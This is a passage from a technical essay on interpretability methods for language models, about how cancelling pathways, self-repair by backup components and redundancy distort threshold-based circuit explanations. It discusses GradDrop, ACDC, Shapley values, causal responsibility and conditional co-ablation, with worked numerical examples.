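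> ĉ(*n*) = (1 / (*L* − 1)) · Σₗ |Îₗ(*n*)|

Suppose the component above is in a network with 24 layers, and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 10. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 2.2) / 23 = 0.53, about five times the plain estimate but only half of the true effect. GradDrop is therefore better for deciding which components to check than for measuring their shares. Kramár and colleagues use it to rank components, then actually patch the highest-ranked ones and run a separate sampling check for any that the ranking missed. GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results.

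To test whether cancellation explained the missed components, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect, using Pythia-12B and a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in. The three worst misses that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. For the first two, other routes must have offset at least 81% and 92% of the direct effect. The third has no direct effect to offset. Two of its indirect routes may have cancelled each other, but the ratio can't show this.

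GradDrop's corrected score is still an estimate of a component's total effect. If a component has a direct effect of +4 and an indirect effect of exactly −4, GradDrop may rank it highly, but actually patching the component will give a total effect of zero, and the analyst will drop it. Anyone who wants the explanation to include such components should follow up a high GradDrop score with path patching and compare each path's effect with the cutoff separately.

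GradDrop helped most with single pairs of prompts. The near-cancellation that makes the gradient misleading tends to be specific to one pair, so averaging over many pairs already removes much of the problem. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop for single pairs but not for larger sets, so it is most useful for explaining one particular answer.

### Cancellation across prompts and positions

Averaging can create cancellation of its own. Kramár and colleagues measure it with a cancellation ratio, where *I*(*x*) is a component's effect on the pair of prompts *x*:

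> cancellation ratio = 1 − |Σ *I*(*x*)| / Σ |*I*(*x*)|

The ratio is 0 if every effect has the same sign and 1 if the positive and negative effects balance exactly. A component that adds 3 logits on six prompts and subtracts 3 on four others has a net sum of 6 and an absolute sum of 30, so its ratio is 0.8. Its average effect is only 0.6 logits, although it shifts every answer by 3. Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio on 120 pairs of name-completion prompts and report that cancellation is frequent, so they average the sizes of the effects in their estimates, not the signed effects.

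A near-zero average can also mean that a component has little effect on any prompt, and resampling the data doesn't always show which explanation is right. Nikankin and colleagues found that some connections' scores changed sign between resamples. Such a connection might have tiny effects on every prompt or large effects that cancel out. Averaging the sizes of the effects, ignoring their signs, distinguishes the two cases, so analysts should report that average alongside the signed one.

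Effects can also cancel within a single prompt, because the same connection operates at every position in the text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a connection that has the highest score of all at one position but ranks last when its scores are summed across positions.

One experiment tested how often cancellation matters by ranking the connections in GPT-2 small for the name-completion task in two ways. The first ranking summed the absolute values of the scores across positions and prompts. The second summed the signed scores across positions, so that they could cancel, and then summed the absolute values of those totals across prompts. The control used the same ranking method on different samples of the data.

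| Connections compared | Difference between the two rankings | Difference between samples |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

Whether scores at different positions can cancel determines about one in six of the top connections. The experiment shows that cancellation changes the rankings, but the scores are gradient estimates, so the true effects may not cancel to the same degree.

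To avoid cancellation, Haklay and colleagues score each connection separately at each position, including the attention connections that carry information between positions. On the task of completing a range of years, this gave circuits about as faithful as the usual method's with far fewer connections. The approach is simple when all prompts have the same length and structure. For other prompts, they divide the text into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. But they add up the signed scores within each span and average them across prompts, so effects can still cancel within a span or across prompts.

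Whether it is an error to let effects cancel across positions depends on whether the explanation describes a head as a whole or its effect at each position. A net effect near zero supports the claim that the head as a whole contributed little to the answer, but not the claim that it did nothing important at any position.

### Absolute values, separate cutoffs and divergence

The simplest way to include opposing pathways is to apply the cutoff to the absolute size of each effect. Conmy and colleagues tried a version of this in ACDC, keeping any connection whose removal changed the logit difference by at least τ in either direction. On the name-completion task, this rule recovered the published circuit less well than the ordinary logit-difference rule, even though that circuit includes the negative name movers.

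They also tried keeping the circuit's logit difference close to the full model's, but this was unstable. Whenever the circuit's logit difference was higher than the model's, removing a helpful connection brought the two closer, so the program discarded connections it would have kept at another point in the search. In one run with an early version of the program, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the full model's was 3.55.

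Absolute values can also exaggerate small effects. If one connection has an effect of 1 at each of twenty positions and another has an effect of 15 at one position, summing absolute values ranks the first connection higher. When Haklay and colleagues compared this method with one that uses only each connection's largest score, the top 1% of connections differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% for the control. Scoring positions separately avoids both this problem and cancellation.

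Another option is to treat supporting and opposing pathways separately. Nikankin and colleagues observed that ranking connections by absolute score can select too many opposing ones, which makes the circuit less faithful. They therefore reserve a fixed proportion of the circuit's connections for those with the highest positive scores and choose the rest by absolute score. On validation data, this lowered the mismatch with the full model in three of six model-task pairs and raised it in the other three. The mismatch fell from 0.041 to 0.022 for the name task in GPT-2 small, but rose from 0.042 to 0.055 for science questions in Gemma-2. The best proportion also varied by task, so the analyst has another setting to justify.

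Reserving places for supporting connections keeps them from being crowded out, but a contribution threshold must also ensure that the explanation mentions large opposing pathways. Measuring each pathway as a share of its own side's total is a poor way to do this, because a small pathway can have a large share. If the only opposing pathway subtracted 0.1 logits, it would account for 100% of the opposition and pass any cutoff.

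A better choice is to divide every effect by the total support. In the original example the total support is 9, so the shares are 67%, 33% and −44%. The analyst can then apply a cutoff to the size of each share, perhaps with a lower one for opposing pathways if readers need to know what might overturn the answer. The supporting shares add up to 100%, and a pathway that takes away only 0.1 logits has a share of about −1%. If the opposing shares total more than 100% in size, the pathways on balance favour the other answer. Like the absolute total, the total support grows if the analyst splits a component into features that offset each other, so the analyst still has to fix the units beforehand.

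Divergence performed best of the measures Conmy and colleagues tried on the name-completion task. They scored how well ACDC distinguished connections in the published circuit from all others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.87 with divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. However, divergence doesn't show whether a pathway supported or opposed the answer, and it also registers changes in the probabilities of unrelated words.

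An analyst can combine the two measures by first using a divergence with a low threshold to find candidate pathways, then measuring each candidate's signed effect on the logit difference. The final cutoff applies to the signed effects, so a pathway that only affects unrelated words drops out, while an opposing one stays if its effect is large enough. This takes more measurements but avoids relying on one number for both the size and direction of an effect.

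### Whether to mention a cancelled pair

Suppose two pathways change the lead of "Mary" over "John" by +5 and −5 logits, and all the other pathways together give "Mary" a lead of 3. Removing the two opposing pathways leaves the lead at 3. Because the pair makes no net difference, by Strevens's standard an explanation of why the model chose "Mary" over "John" should leave it out. A large network may contain many such pairs, and listing them all could make it hard to find the pathways that decided the answer.

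The case for mentioning the pair is that the pathways may not always cancel. If the +5 pathway stops working, the lead changes from +3 to −2 and the model answers "John". In a model that assesses loan applications, a high income might add 5 points and a large debt might subtract 5. An explanation that omits both because they cancel would correctly describe what decided the application, but the applicant wouldn't learn that paying off the debt could change the result.

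If two opposing pathways can vary independently, as income and debt can, an explanation should mention both when either is above the cutoff. If the opposing pathway only takes the supporting pathway's output and subtracts the same amount, the two rise and fall together, and an explanation can treat them as one pathway with no net effect. The negative name movers fall between these two cases. Their opposition weakens when the name movers are missing, so it depends partly on them, but it cancels only some of their effect.

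An analyst can test whether two pathways reliably cancel by measuring both effects on varied prompts. If they cancel on nearly all prompts, they can go in a note on what the explanation leaves out. If they cancel on the prompt being explained but not on similar ones, the explanation should include them, usually in one sentence: "Two further pathways, of about 5 logits each, cancelled out on this prompt." The sentence should also include what each pathway responds to, because readers need that to work out when the pathways would stop cancelling.

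## Pathways that take over when another is removed

A network can lose a pathway and still give the same answer, because later components make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it lowers the measured effects of both the lost pathway and its backup. Suppose pathway A produces the whole 4-logit lead of "Mary" over "John", while pathway B adds nothing but would add 3.5 logits if A stopped working. Ablating A alone lowers the lead by only 0.5, because B takes over, and ablating B alone changes nothing, because A still works. Their measured shares are 12.5% and 0%, so with a 15% cutoff an explanation could omit both, although ablating them together would remove the whole lead.

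### Two small effects that hide a large one

Something close to this happens in the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used prompts on which the right name led by 2.57 logits. Ablating all three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, lowered the lead by only 0.28, or about 11%. Ablating them together with the eight backup name movers had 1.9 times the effect of the separate ablations combined.

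If the three name movers shared the 11% equally, each would have less than 4%. An explanation with a 5% cutoff could then describe how the model arrives at "Mary" without mentioning any of the heads that normally copy the name.

Lowering the cutoff enough to include the backups would also include many irrelevant heads. When Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a known backup ranked above a non-backup about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. They also prove that a perfectly idle backup and a useless component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network, so no cutoff on those quantities can separate them.

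Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, explanations based on single ablations would systematically leave out pathways that carry the more redundantly encoded kinds.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups while checking whether they had missed any name movers. When they ablated all three known name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their path patching on the ablated model and picked the eight heads with the largest direct effects. Before the ablation, four of these had already behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had copied the subject's name. Because the eight heads did not all share a role before the ablation, the label "backup" describes only what they do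 after it.

They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and could teach the other parts to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't depend on dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

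McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced each layer's output with its output from a different prompt and measured the total effect on the score of the model's preferred answer. They compared this with the layer's direct effect on that score, which bypasses later layers. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because later layers also lose the original output, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

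To find out why, they compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation, and found two kinds of response. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more, as layer 20 did after the ablation of layer 18, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. At that rate, a layer that supplies 15% of an answer's score would appear to supply only 4.5% when ablated.

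McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a tiny model that has an input *u*, a pathway *x* that normally equals *u*, and an output *y* = *x* + *f*, where *f* is the response of a later part.

| Response | What the later part adds | Output normally | Output with *x* set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −*x* | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 while *x* = *u*, otherwise *u* | *u* | *u* |

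Ablating *x* has no effect under either erasure or self-repair, so a cutoff based on the measured effect can't distinguish them. Before the ablation, *x* had no net influence on the output under erasure but supplied all of the output under self-repair.

### How much of a loss is repaired

Whole layers are large units, and prompts about facts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They defined the repair as

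> self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head had contributed 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely by token. For the same head, the network restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the ablation had removed on others, so ablating the head sometimes raised the correct token's score. Multiplying all the measured shares by the same factor therefore can't correct them for self-repair.

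Part of the repair came from a step that contains no heads or neurons of its own. Before computing the logits, the network rescales its running sum to a standard size, an operation called LayerNorm. Removing a head that agreed with the rest of the sum makes the sum smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. For a head in the last layer of a model whose final heads and MLP run in parallel, Rushing and Nanda derive

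> Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE

where *S* and *S*′ are the size of the sum before and after the ablation. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

On the tokens where each head contributed most, LayerNorm compensated for about 30% of the head's direct effect on average, a figure that Rushing and Nanda treat as rough. But LayerNorm doesn't explain the backups in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues held its rescaling fixed, the known backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects.

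Another part of the repair came from neurons that normally oppose the ablated head. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, ablating the head also ends the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most active one restored at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

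Rushing and Nanda think that circuit analysis can usually tolerate incomplete repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. This applies to the very largest pathways, but smaller ones can fall below a threshold. If the network repairs 70% of every loss, a 5% cutoff misses every pathway with a true share between 5% and almost 17%. As Mueller notes, a cutoff turns graded effects into a list of causes and non-causes, so partial repair can remove a pathway from the explanation entirely.

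### Weakening a component by degrees

These experiments all replaced a component's output in one step, so they can't show whether a later component switches on at some threshold or responds in proportion to how much is missing. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) weakened components gradually instead.

Their main task was to judge whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact, and tested Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues called these neurons the core and measured how later "directions" responded to them. A direction is a neuron or a similarly small unit that always writes the same pattern, more or less strongly, into the running sum. The experiment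 works as follows:

1. Record the core neuron's activation on a statement, *a*, and on its partner, *a*′. Let *m* be the midpoint between them and Δ = *a*′ − *a*.
2. Run the statement with the core set to *m* − λΔ/2. The number λ is the dose. At a dose of 1 the core is normal, at 0 it carries no information about which statement it is reading, and at −1 it has the partner's value.
3. Replace a later direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core has received the mirror-image dose.
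4. Record how far this lowers the lead of the right verdict. The fall is the direction's contribution at that dose.

If the core neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the doses 1, 0 and −1 set it to 6, 4 and 2. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a dose of −2. An analyst who uses zero ablation only to remove the neuron's signal therefore pushes it well past its value on the false statement. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose varies from pair to pair.

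Between doses of 1 and −1, a direction's contribution *E* roughly followed a straight line:

> *E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core's dose, and the slope γ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if it is positive. One neuron in Gemma had a slope of −0.73 and an own contribution of about −0.22, averaged over true and false statements. According to the fitted line, it subtracts about 0.94 logits from the right verdict when the core is normal and 0.22 when the core's signal is gone. Removing the signal therefore only makes the neuron subtract 0.73 logits less, though this appears to be a repair triggered by the removal.

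| | Factual verdicts, four models | Name completion, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Later parts that the core can reach | 81 directions | 10 heads |
| Parts counted as following the law | 68 | 7 |
| Counterweights | 52 | 7 |
| Relays | 16 | 0 |

The 68 directions are those whose slope was reliably different from zero, which doesn't by itself show that their responses are straight lines. Ahmad and colleagues ran a better test, using doses of ½ and −½ that they measured only after fitting the lines. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation at these doses, depending on the model. Joining the neighbouring measurements did better, and a curve did better still, so the true relation bends a little. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the lines no longer apply.

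The slopes also have a basis in the network's weights. Directions whose inputs more closely match the core's output tend to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55–0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the connection exists before ablation. But the match doesn't indicate the slope's sign, and it predicts a direction's contribution in the intact network about as well as it predicts the slope. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked for it.

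For GPT-2 small, the core was two of the three name movers, both in layer 9. The seven later heads that followed the law were the third name mover, one negative name mover and five backups. The negative name mover, head 7 in layer 10, had a slope of −0.89, while the slopes of the five backups added up to −0.31. By this measure, most of the compensation came from head 7 opposing the answer less strongly. The remaining three heads were two backups that barely responded and the other negative name mover, whose response was curved. That negative name mover receives the core's signal largely through head 7, and when Ahmad and colleagues dosed head 7 as well, its response became linear.

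The evidence covers only one word of output on two tasks, and ten heads are too few to show how general the law is. In the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about networks as a whole. The GPT-2 result also depends partly on the measurements at a dose of 1. Without them, two of the later heads no longer pass, and one earlier head, which the core can't affect, now passes. The law also doesn't cover every ordinary ablation, since mean ablation of one of the two name movers fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

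### Opposition all along, or a dormant part switching on

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present. In the older picture, a dormant component takes over a job left undone. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that a network might work this way because each layer refines the running sum as a draft of the answer. Several heads could then do the same job, and the first to do it would leave nothing for the others. Backup name movers do copy names in other kinds of text, and they began copying names in this task when Rushing and Nanda gave them the input that the name movers normally receive. But previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have backups of this kind.

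The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues report don't rule out switching, because they were fitted to averages over hundreds of prompt pairs. On a single pair, a switch should produce a flat stretch and then a jump. But if a component switched on at a different dose for each pair, and those doses were spread evenly over the range, the average would still be a straight line. Ruling this out would require the responses on individual pairs.

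The word "opposition" also fits some components better than others. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups in GPT-2 small directly added 0.57 logits to the right name's lead while the name movers were working, and 1.68 after their removal. As a group, then, they were neither dormant nor opposed to the answer. The law allows for this, because a component with a negative slope can still have a positive contribution. The components in this invented example all have a slope of −0.7:

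| Component | Own contribution | With the core working | With the core's signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Idle backup | +0.7 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Active backup | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |

Each of the three components restores 0.7 logits when the core fails. If the answer leads by 4 logits in the intact network, the opponent's share of that lead is −18%, the idle backup's is 0% and the active backup's is 13%. With a 10% cutoff on the absolute share, an explanation must therefore mention the opponent and the active backup, but not the idle one. Ahmad and colleagues may be right that all three respond by the same rule, but which ones to mention depends on what each contributed while the core was working.

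### Whether to mention an idle backup

It is hard to decide whether an explanation must mention a backup component that stayed idle. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an answer is the one that acted or the ones that would have compensated for its loss, and they suggest drawing on theories of what causes a particular event.

Philosophers call a similar problem preemption. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, seeing this, doesn't fire. The dictator would have died even if the first assassin had done nothing, so the simplest test of a cause, whether the effect would have happened without it, fails to count the first assassin's shot. Single ablation applies the same test, and it understates the name movers' contribution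 for the same reason. Mueller therefore classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as cases of preemption.

A better test, developed by philosophers who use causal models, works even when the backup is already in motion. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. If we instead hold fixed that Suzy's rock hit, the bottle breaks whether or not Billy throws, so his throw wasn't a cause.

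An analyst can keep backups from compensating by freezing them at their normal outputs before ablating the main pathway. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight backups, the loss from removing the name movers rose by 0.57 logits, from 0.28 to 0.85, which raised the name movers' share from 11% to 33%. Even 33% may be too low, since other heads could still react, but it is a fairer number to compare with the cutoff because it excludes the help that the backups gave only after the ablation.

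By this test, an idle backup did not cause the answer, because ablating it while the name movers keep their normal outputs changes nothing. Its large effect after the name movers are removed shows what it can do in a situation that never arose on that prompt. A general preference for detail doesn't make the backup relevant either. *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit, 1992) describes a widespread assumption that, other things being equal, a finer-grained explanation is better. That assumption concerns the mechanism that produced the outcome, which did not include the idle backup.

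The argument for mentioning the backup starts from Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. A circuit without backups fails this criterion badly once the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues motivate the criterion with two identical sub-circuits that both operate on every prompt, so an explanation that omits one leaves out something the network used. But the network doesn't use an idle backup, so the example doesn't show that an explanation of a single answer must include it.

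The stronger reason is that readers use explanations to predict the effects of changes. Many readers told that three heads copied "Mary" to the output would conclude that the model would fail without them. On Gong and colleagues' prompts, the model would keep 89% of its lead without those heads. The mistake could be serious in a model that assesses loan applications. If an engineer disables the only pathway known to respond to an applicant's race, and an unmentioned backup takes over, the decisions may hardly change.

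An explanation should not have to list every possible backup. A component may be idle after one removal and important after another, and even GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 10,296 pairs of heads that could be removed. Rushing and Nanda also warn that ablation can put a network into states that no real input would produce, so some backups may never act outside an experiment. An explanation should have to mention a backup only if it acts after a stated change that someone might make or that could occur in normal use.

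An explanation of why the model answered "Mary" on one prompt may therefore omit a backup that contributed nothing, as long as it doesn't imply that the answer depended on the pathways it names. If it also predicts what would happen without the name movers, it must mention whatever would take over. The analyst can use the same cutoff for both, applying it to contributions in the intact network for the explanation and to contributions after the removal for the prediction. In GPT-2 small, the eight backups together directly supplied 22% of the lead before the name movers were removed and 73% afterwards. With a 25% cutoff, the analyst could omit them from an explanation of the original answer but would have to include them in a prediction about the damaged model.

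## Testing pathways together, including those left out

Ablating pathways one at a time misses backups and pathways that do the same job at the same time. Joint ablation, which removes several pathways at once, can reveal both. Suppose a network's output is 10, of which 6 depends on having either pathway P or pathway Q, and the other 4 depends on pathway R. P and Q are both active, but one is enough, so ablating either alone doesn't change the output. Ablating R lowers the output by 4, or 40%. With a 5% cutoff on single ablations, an explanation must mention R but doesn't have to mention P or Q, even though ablating P and Q together would lower the output by 6.

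### Shapley values and dilution

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides a total among parts whose effects overlap. The analyst removes every part, then restores them one at a time and records how much each one adds. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all possible orders of restoring the parts.

Three pathways can return in six orders. P comes before Q in three of them and adds 6 each time. In the other three, Q has already supplied those units, so P adds nothing. P's value is therefore 3, and so is Q's. R adds 4 in every order.

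| Method | P | Q | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one pathway from the intact network | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Restore one pathway after removing all three | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the output. They give shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, so an explanation with a 5% cutoff must mention all three pathways.

This solution fails when many pathways can replace one another. Suppose that instead of P and Q, the network has twenty pathways, any one of which can supply the 6 units. Each has a Shapley value of 0.3, or 3% of the output, so with a 5% cutoff the explanation may omit all twenty, although together they supply 60% of the output. Thirteen would be enough, since 60% divided by 13 is 4.6%.

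*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit among a language model's separate attempts at a problem. It proves that, in general, *m* isolated duplicates each receive 1/*m* of the value they create together. The paper presents this as an advantage over leaving out one attempt at a time, which can underestimate what duplicates contribute. This is a good reason to use Shapley values for dividing credit, but a cutoff on individual values can still exclude every duplicate in the group.

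Shapley values also don't show whether a pathway is redundant. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives the example of two identical models, either of which can do the whole job. Each has a value of ½, although removing either one changes nothing. Similarly, P, Q and R would still have values of 3, 3 and 4 in a network where each added that amount, but disabling P would then remove 3 units instead of none.

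Shapley values also give credit to idle backups. In the earlier case, pathway A produces the whole 4-logit lead of "Mary", and B adds nothing, though it would add 3.5 logits if A failed. Their Shapley values are 2.25 and 1.75, so B gets 44% of the credit. This happens because Shapley values depend on what each combination of pathways could produce, not on which pathways produced the lead on a particular prompt.

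Computing Shapley values exactly is rarely practical. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the number of evaluations for a model with 32 layers at 32 × 2³², or about 137 billion. An analyst can instead average over a random sample of the orders in which components are added, but then has to allow for sampling error when a contribution is near the cutoff.

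### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a different measure for outcomes with several causes. A cause's degree of responsibility is

> 1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. After a win of 1001–0 it is 1/501.

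In the worked example, the output of 10 depends on P only if Q is missing. P and Q therefore each have a responsibility of ½, and R has a responsibility of 1. These numbers add up to 2, so they aren't shares of a total.

Each pathway's responsibility also shrinks as more interchangeable pathways are added. With twenty, the analyst would have to remove nineteen before the last one mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/20, which just meets a 5% cutoff. Adding one more pathway would lower each one's responsibility to 4.8% and exclude all twenty-one.

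Responsibility handles idle backups better than Shapley values do. In the earlier example of Suzy and Billy, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a responsibility of ½, because Billy's throw makes hers less decisive, and give Billy 0.

### Applying the cutoff to a group

An analyst can avoid dilution by applying the cutoff to the joint effect of a group. The twenty interchangeable pathways have a joint effect of 6, or 60%, so the explanation has to mention them. Instead of listing them all in the main text, the analyst can accurately write, "Any one of twenty pathways can supply these 6 units."

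A cutoff for groups needs a further condition, because any large enough collection of small pathways would pass it. Fifty unrelated pathways that contribute 0.1 each have a joint effect of 5, half of the output. Their separate effects also add up to 5, whereas those of P and Q add up to 0. A joint effect well above the sum of the separate effects is evidence that the pathways can replace one another, so the analyst should treat them as a group.

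Such groups are hard to find. Testing pairs would reveal P and Q, but not the twenty interchangeable pathways, since removing any nineteen of them has no effect. A large network has too many possible groups to test them all, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit as a combination of three kinds of logic gate, each made up of one receiving component and the connections that feed it. The connections a search finds depend on whether it uses noising, which corrupts parts of a normal run, or denoising, which restores parts of a corrupted run.

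| Gate | How the inputs combine | Inputs that noising finds | Inputs that denoising finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The receiver needs all of them | All | None, or only some |
| OR | The receiver needs any one of them | None, or only some | All |
| ADDER | Each adds its own amount | All | All |

P and Q are the inputs to an OR gate, and R adds to that gate's output through an ADDER. A noising search that discards connections one at a time keeps only P or Q, whichever it tests last. A gradient-based method that scores every connection in the intact network misses both. With denoising, the same problem affects AND gates instead.

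AND gates also violate an assumption behind some uses of Shapley values. *MinShap* (2026), a Shapley-based framework for redundancy, assumes that if restoring a part has no effect when one set of parts is active, it will still have no effect when more parts are active. An input to an AND gate breaks this assumption because it does nothing until the other input is active. The paper also lists strong redundancy and reorganisation after ablation as reasons the assumption may fail in circuits.

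A faithful circuit must reproduce the network's output, and the smallest one keeps only one branch of each OR gate. Once P supplies the 6 units, adding Q makes the circuit larger without bringing its output any closer to the network's. The circuit must keep every input to an AND gate, because losing one disables the gate, and every input to an ADDER, because each adds a separate contribution.

Chen and colleagues measure completeness in the weaker way, by the damage from removing the whole circuit. By this measure, the smallest complete circuit keeps every branch of an OR gate but only one input to an AND gate, since removing that input is enough to disable the gate. Minimising a circuit for either criterion alone can therefore leave out connections that the network uses.

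They solve this by running both kinds of search. They classify connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small and measured the damage on the name-completion task. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

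The labels still depend on the cutoffs. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising results and be mislabeled as AND connections. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping about the same number of connections from each search.

Combining the searches roughly doubles the work. On three tasks, removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing noising circuits of the same size. The results were also more repeatable. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, combining the searches reduced the average difference between two runs by about 22 connections with Conmy and colleagues' program, ACDC, and by about 90 with a method that learns which connections to keep. The combined circuits were no more faithful, as the analysis predicts, because one branch of an OR gate is enough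 for faithfulness.

The inputs to an OR gate nearly always had the same function, so an explanation can often describe them as one item. ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates, which suggests that simple shares may work reasonably well for much of the behaviour.

Whether an explanation must mention both branches of an OR gate is a separate question. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl discuss two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. If the fire needed both matches, an explanation must name both arsonists, because naming one would leave the listener looking for an accomplice. If either match was enough, naming either arsonist explains the fire. By that standard, mentioning P would be enough to explain the 6 units.

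A contribution threshold is more demanding because it requires an explanation to report all the large contributions. Q was as active as P, and a reader told only about P will wrongly expect the output to fall when P stops working. Saying "P or Q" prevents this mistake and adds only two words.

### Conditional co-ablation

Denoising restores the output that a component had in the normal run, so it can't reveal a backup that produced nothing in that run. Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation to find such backups. The analyst supplies a main set of components, *S*, and looks for others that become more important after its removal:

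1. Run the intact model and record the logits for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Restore the candidates, ablate the whole main set *S* and record the new logits.
4. With *S* still missing, ablate each candidate as well and record the change from the logits in step 3.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4. Rank the candidates by the result, with the largest increase first.

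In symbols, the score for a candidate *u* is

> score(*u*) = *E*(change from ablating *u* without *S*) − *E*(change from ablating *u* with *S* present)

*E* is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over the prompts. Changes to likely tokens therefore affect *E* more, and adding the same amount to every logit does not affect it.

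In the worked example, suppose the main set is P and the analyst measures the loss of output. Ablating Q reduces the output by 0 while P is present and by 6 after P is removed, so Q's score is 6. Ablating R reduces it by 4 whether or not P is present, so R's score is 0 even though R is important.

The previous section mentioned Gong and colleagues' proof that an idle backup can look exactly like a useless component in the intact model. The proof uses a model whose output is

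> base + [*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*] × *w*

Here *q* is 1 while the main set works and 0 after its removal, *b* is the backup's activation, and *w* is the contribution the answer needs. A useless component has activation *n*, which doesn't appear in the formula. Both *b* and *n* are normally 1.

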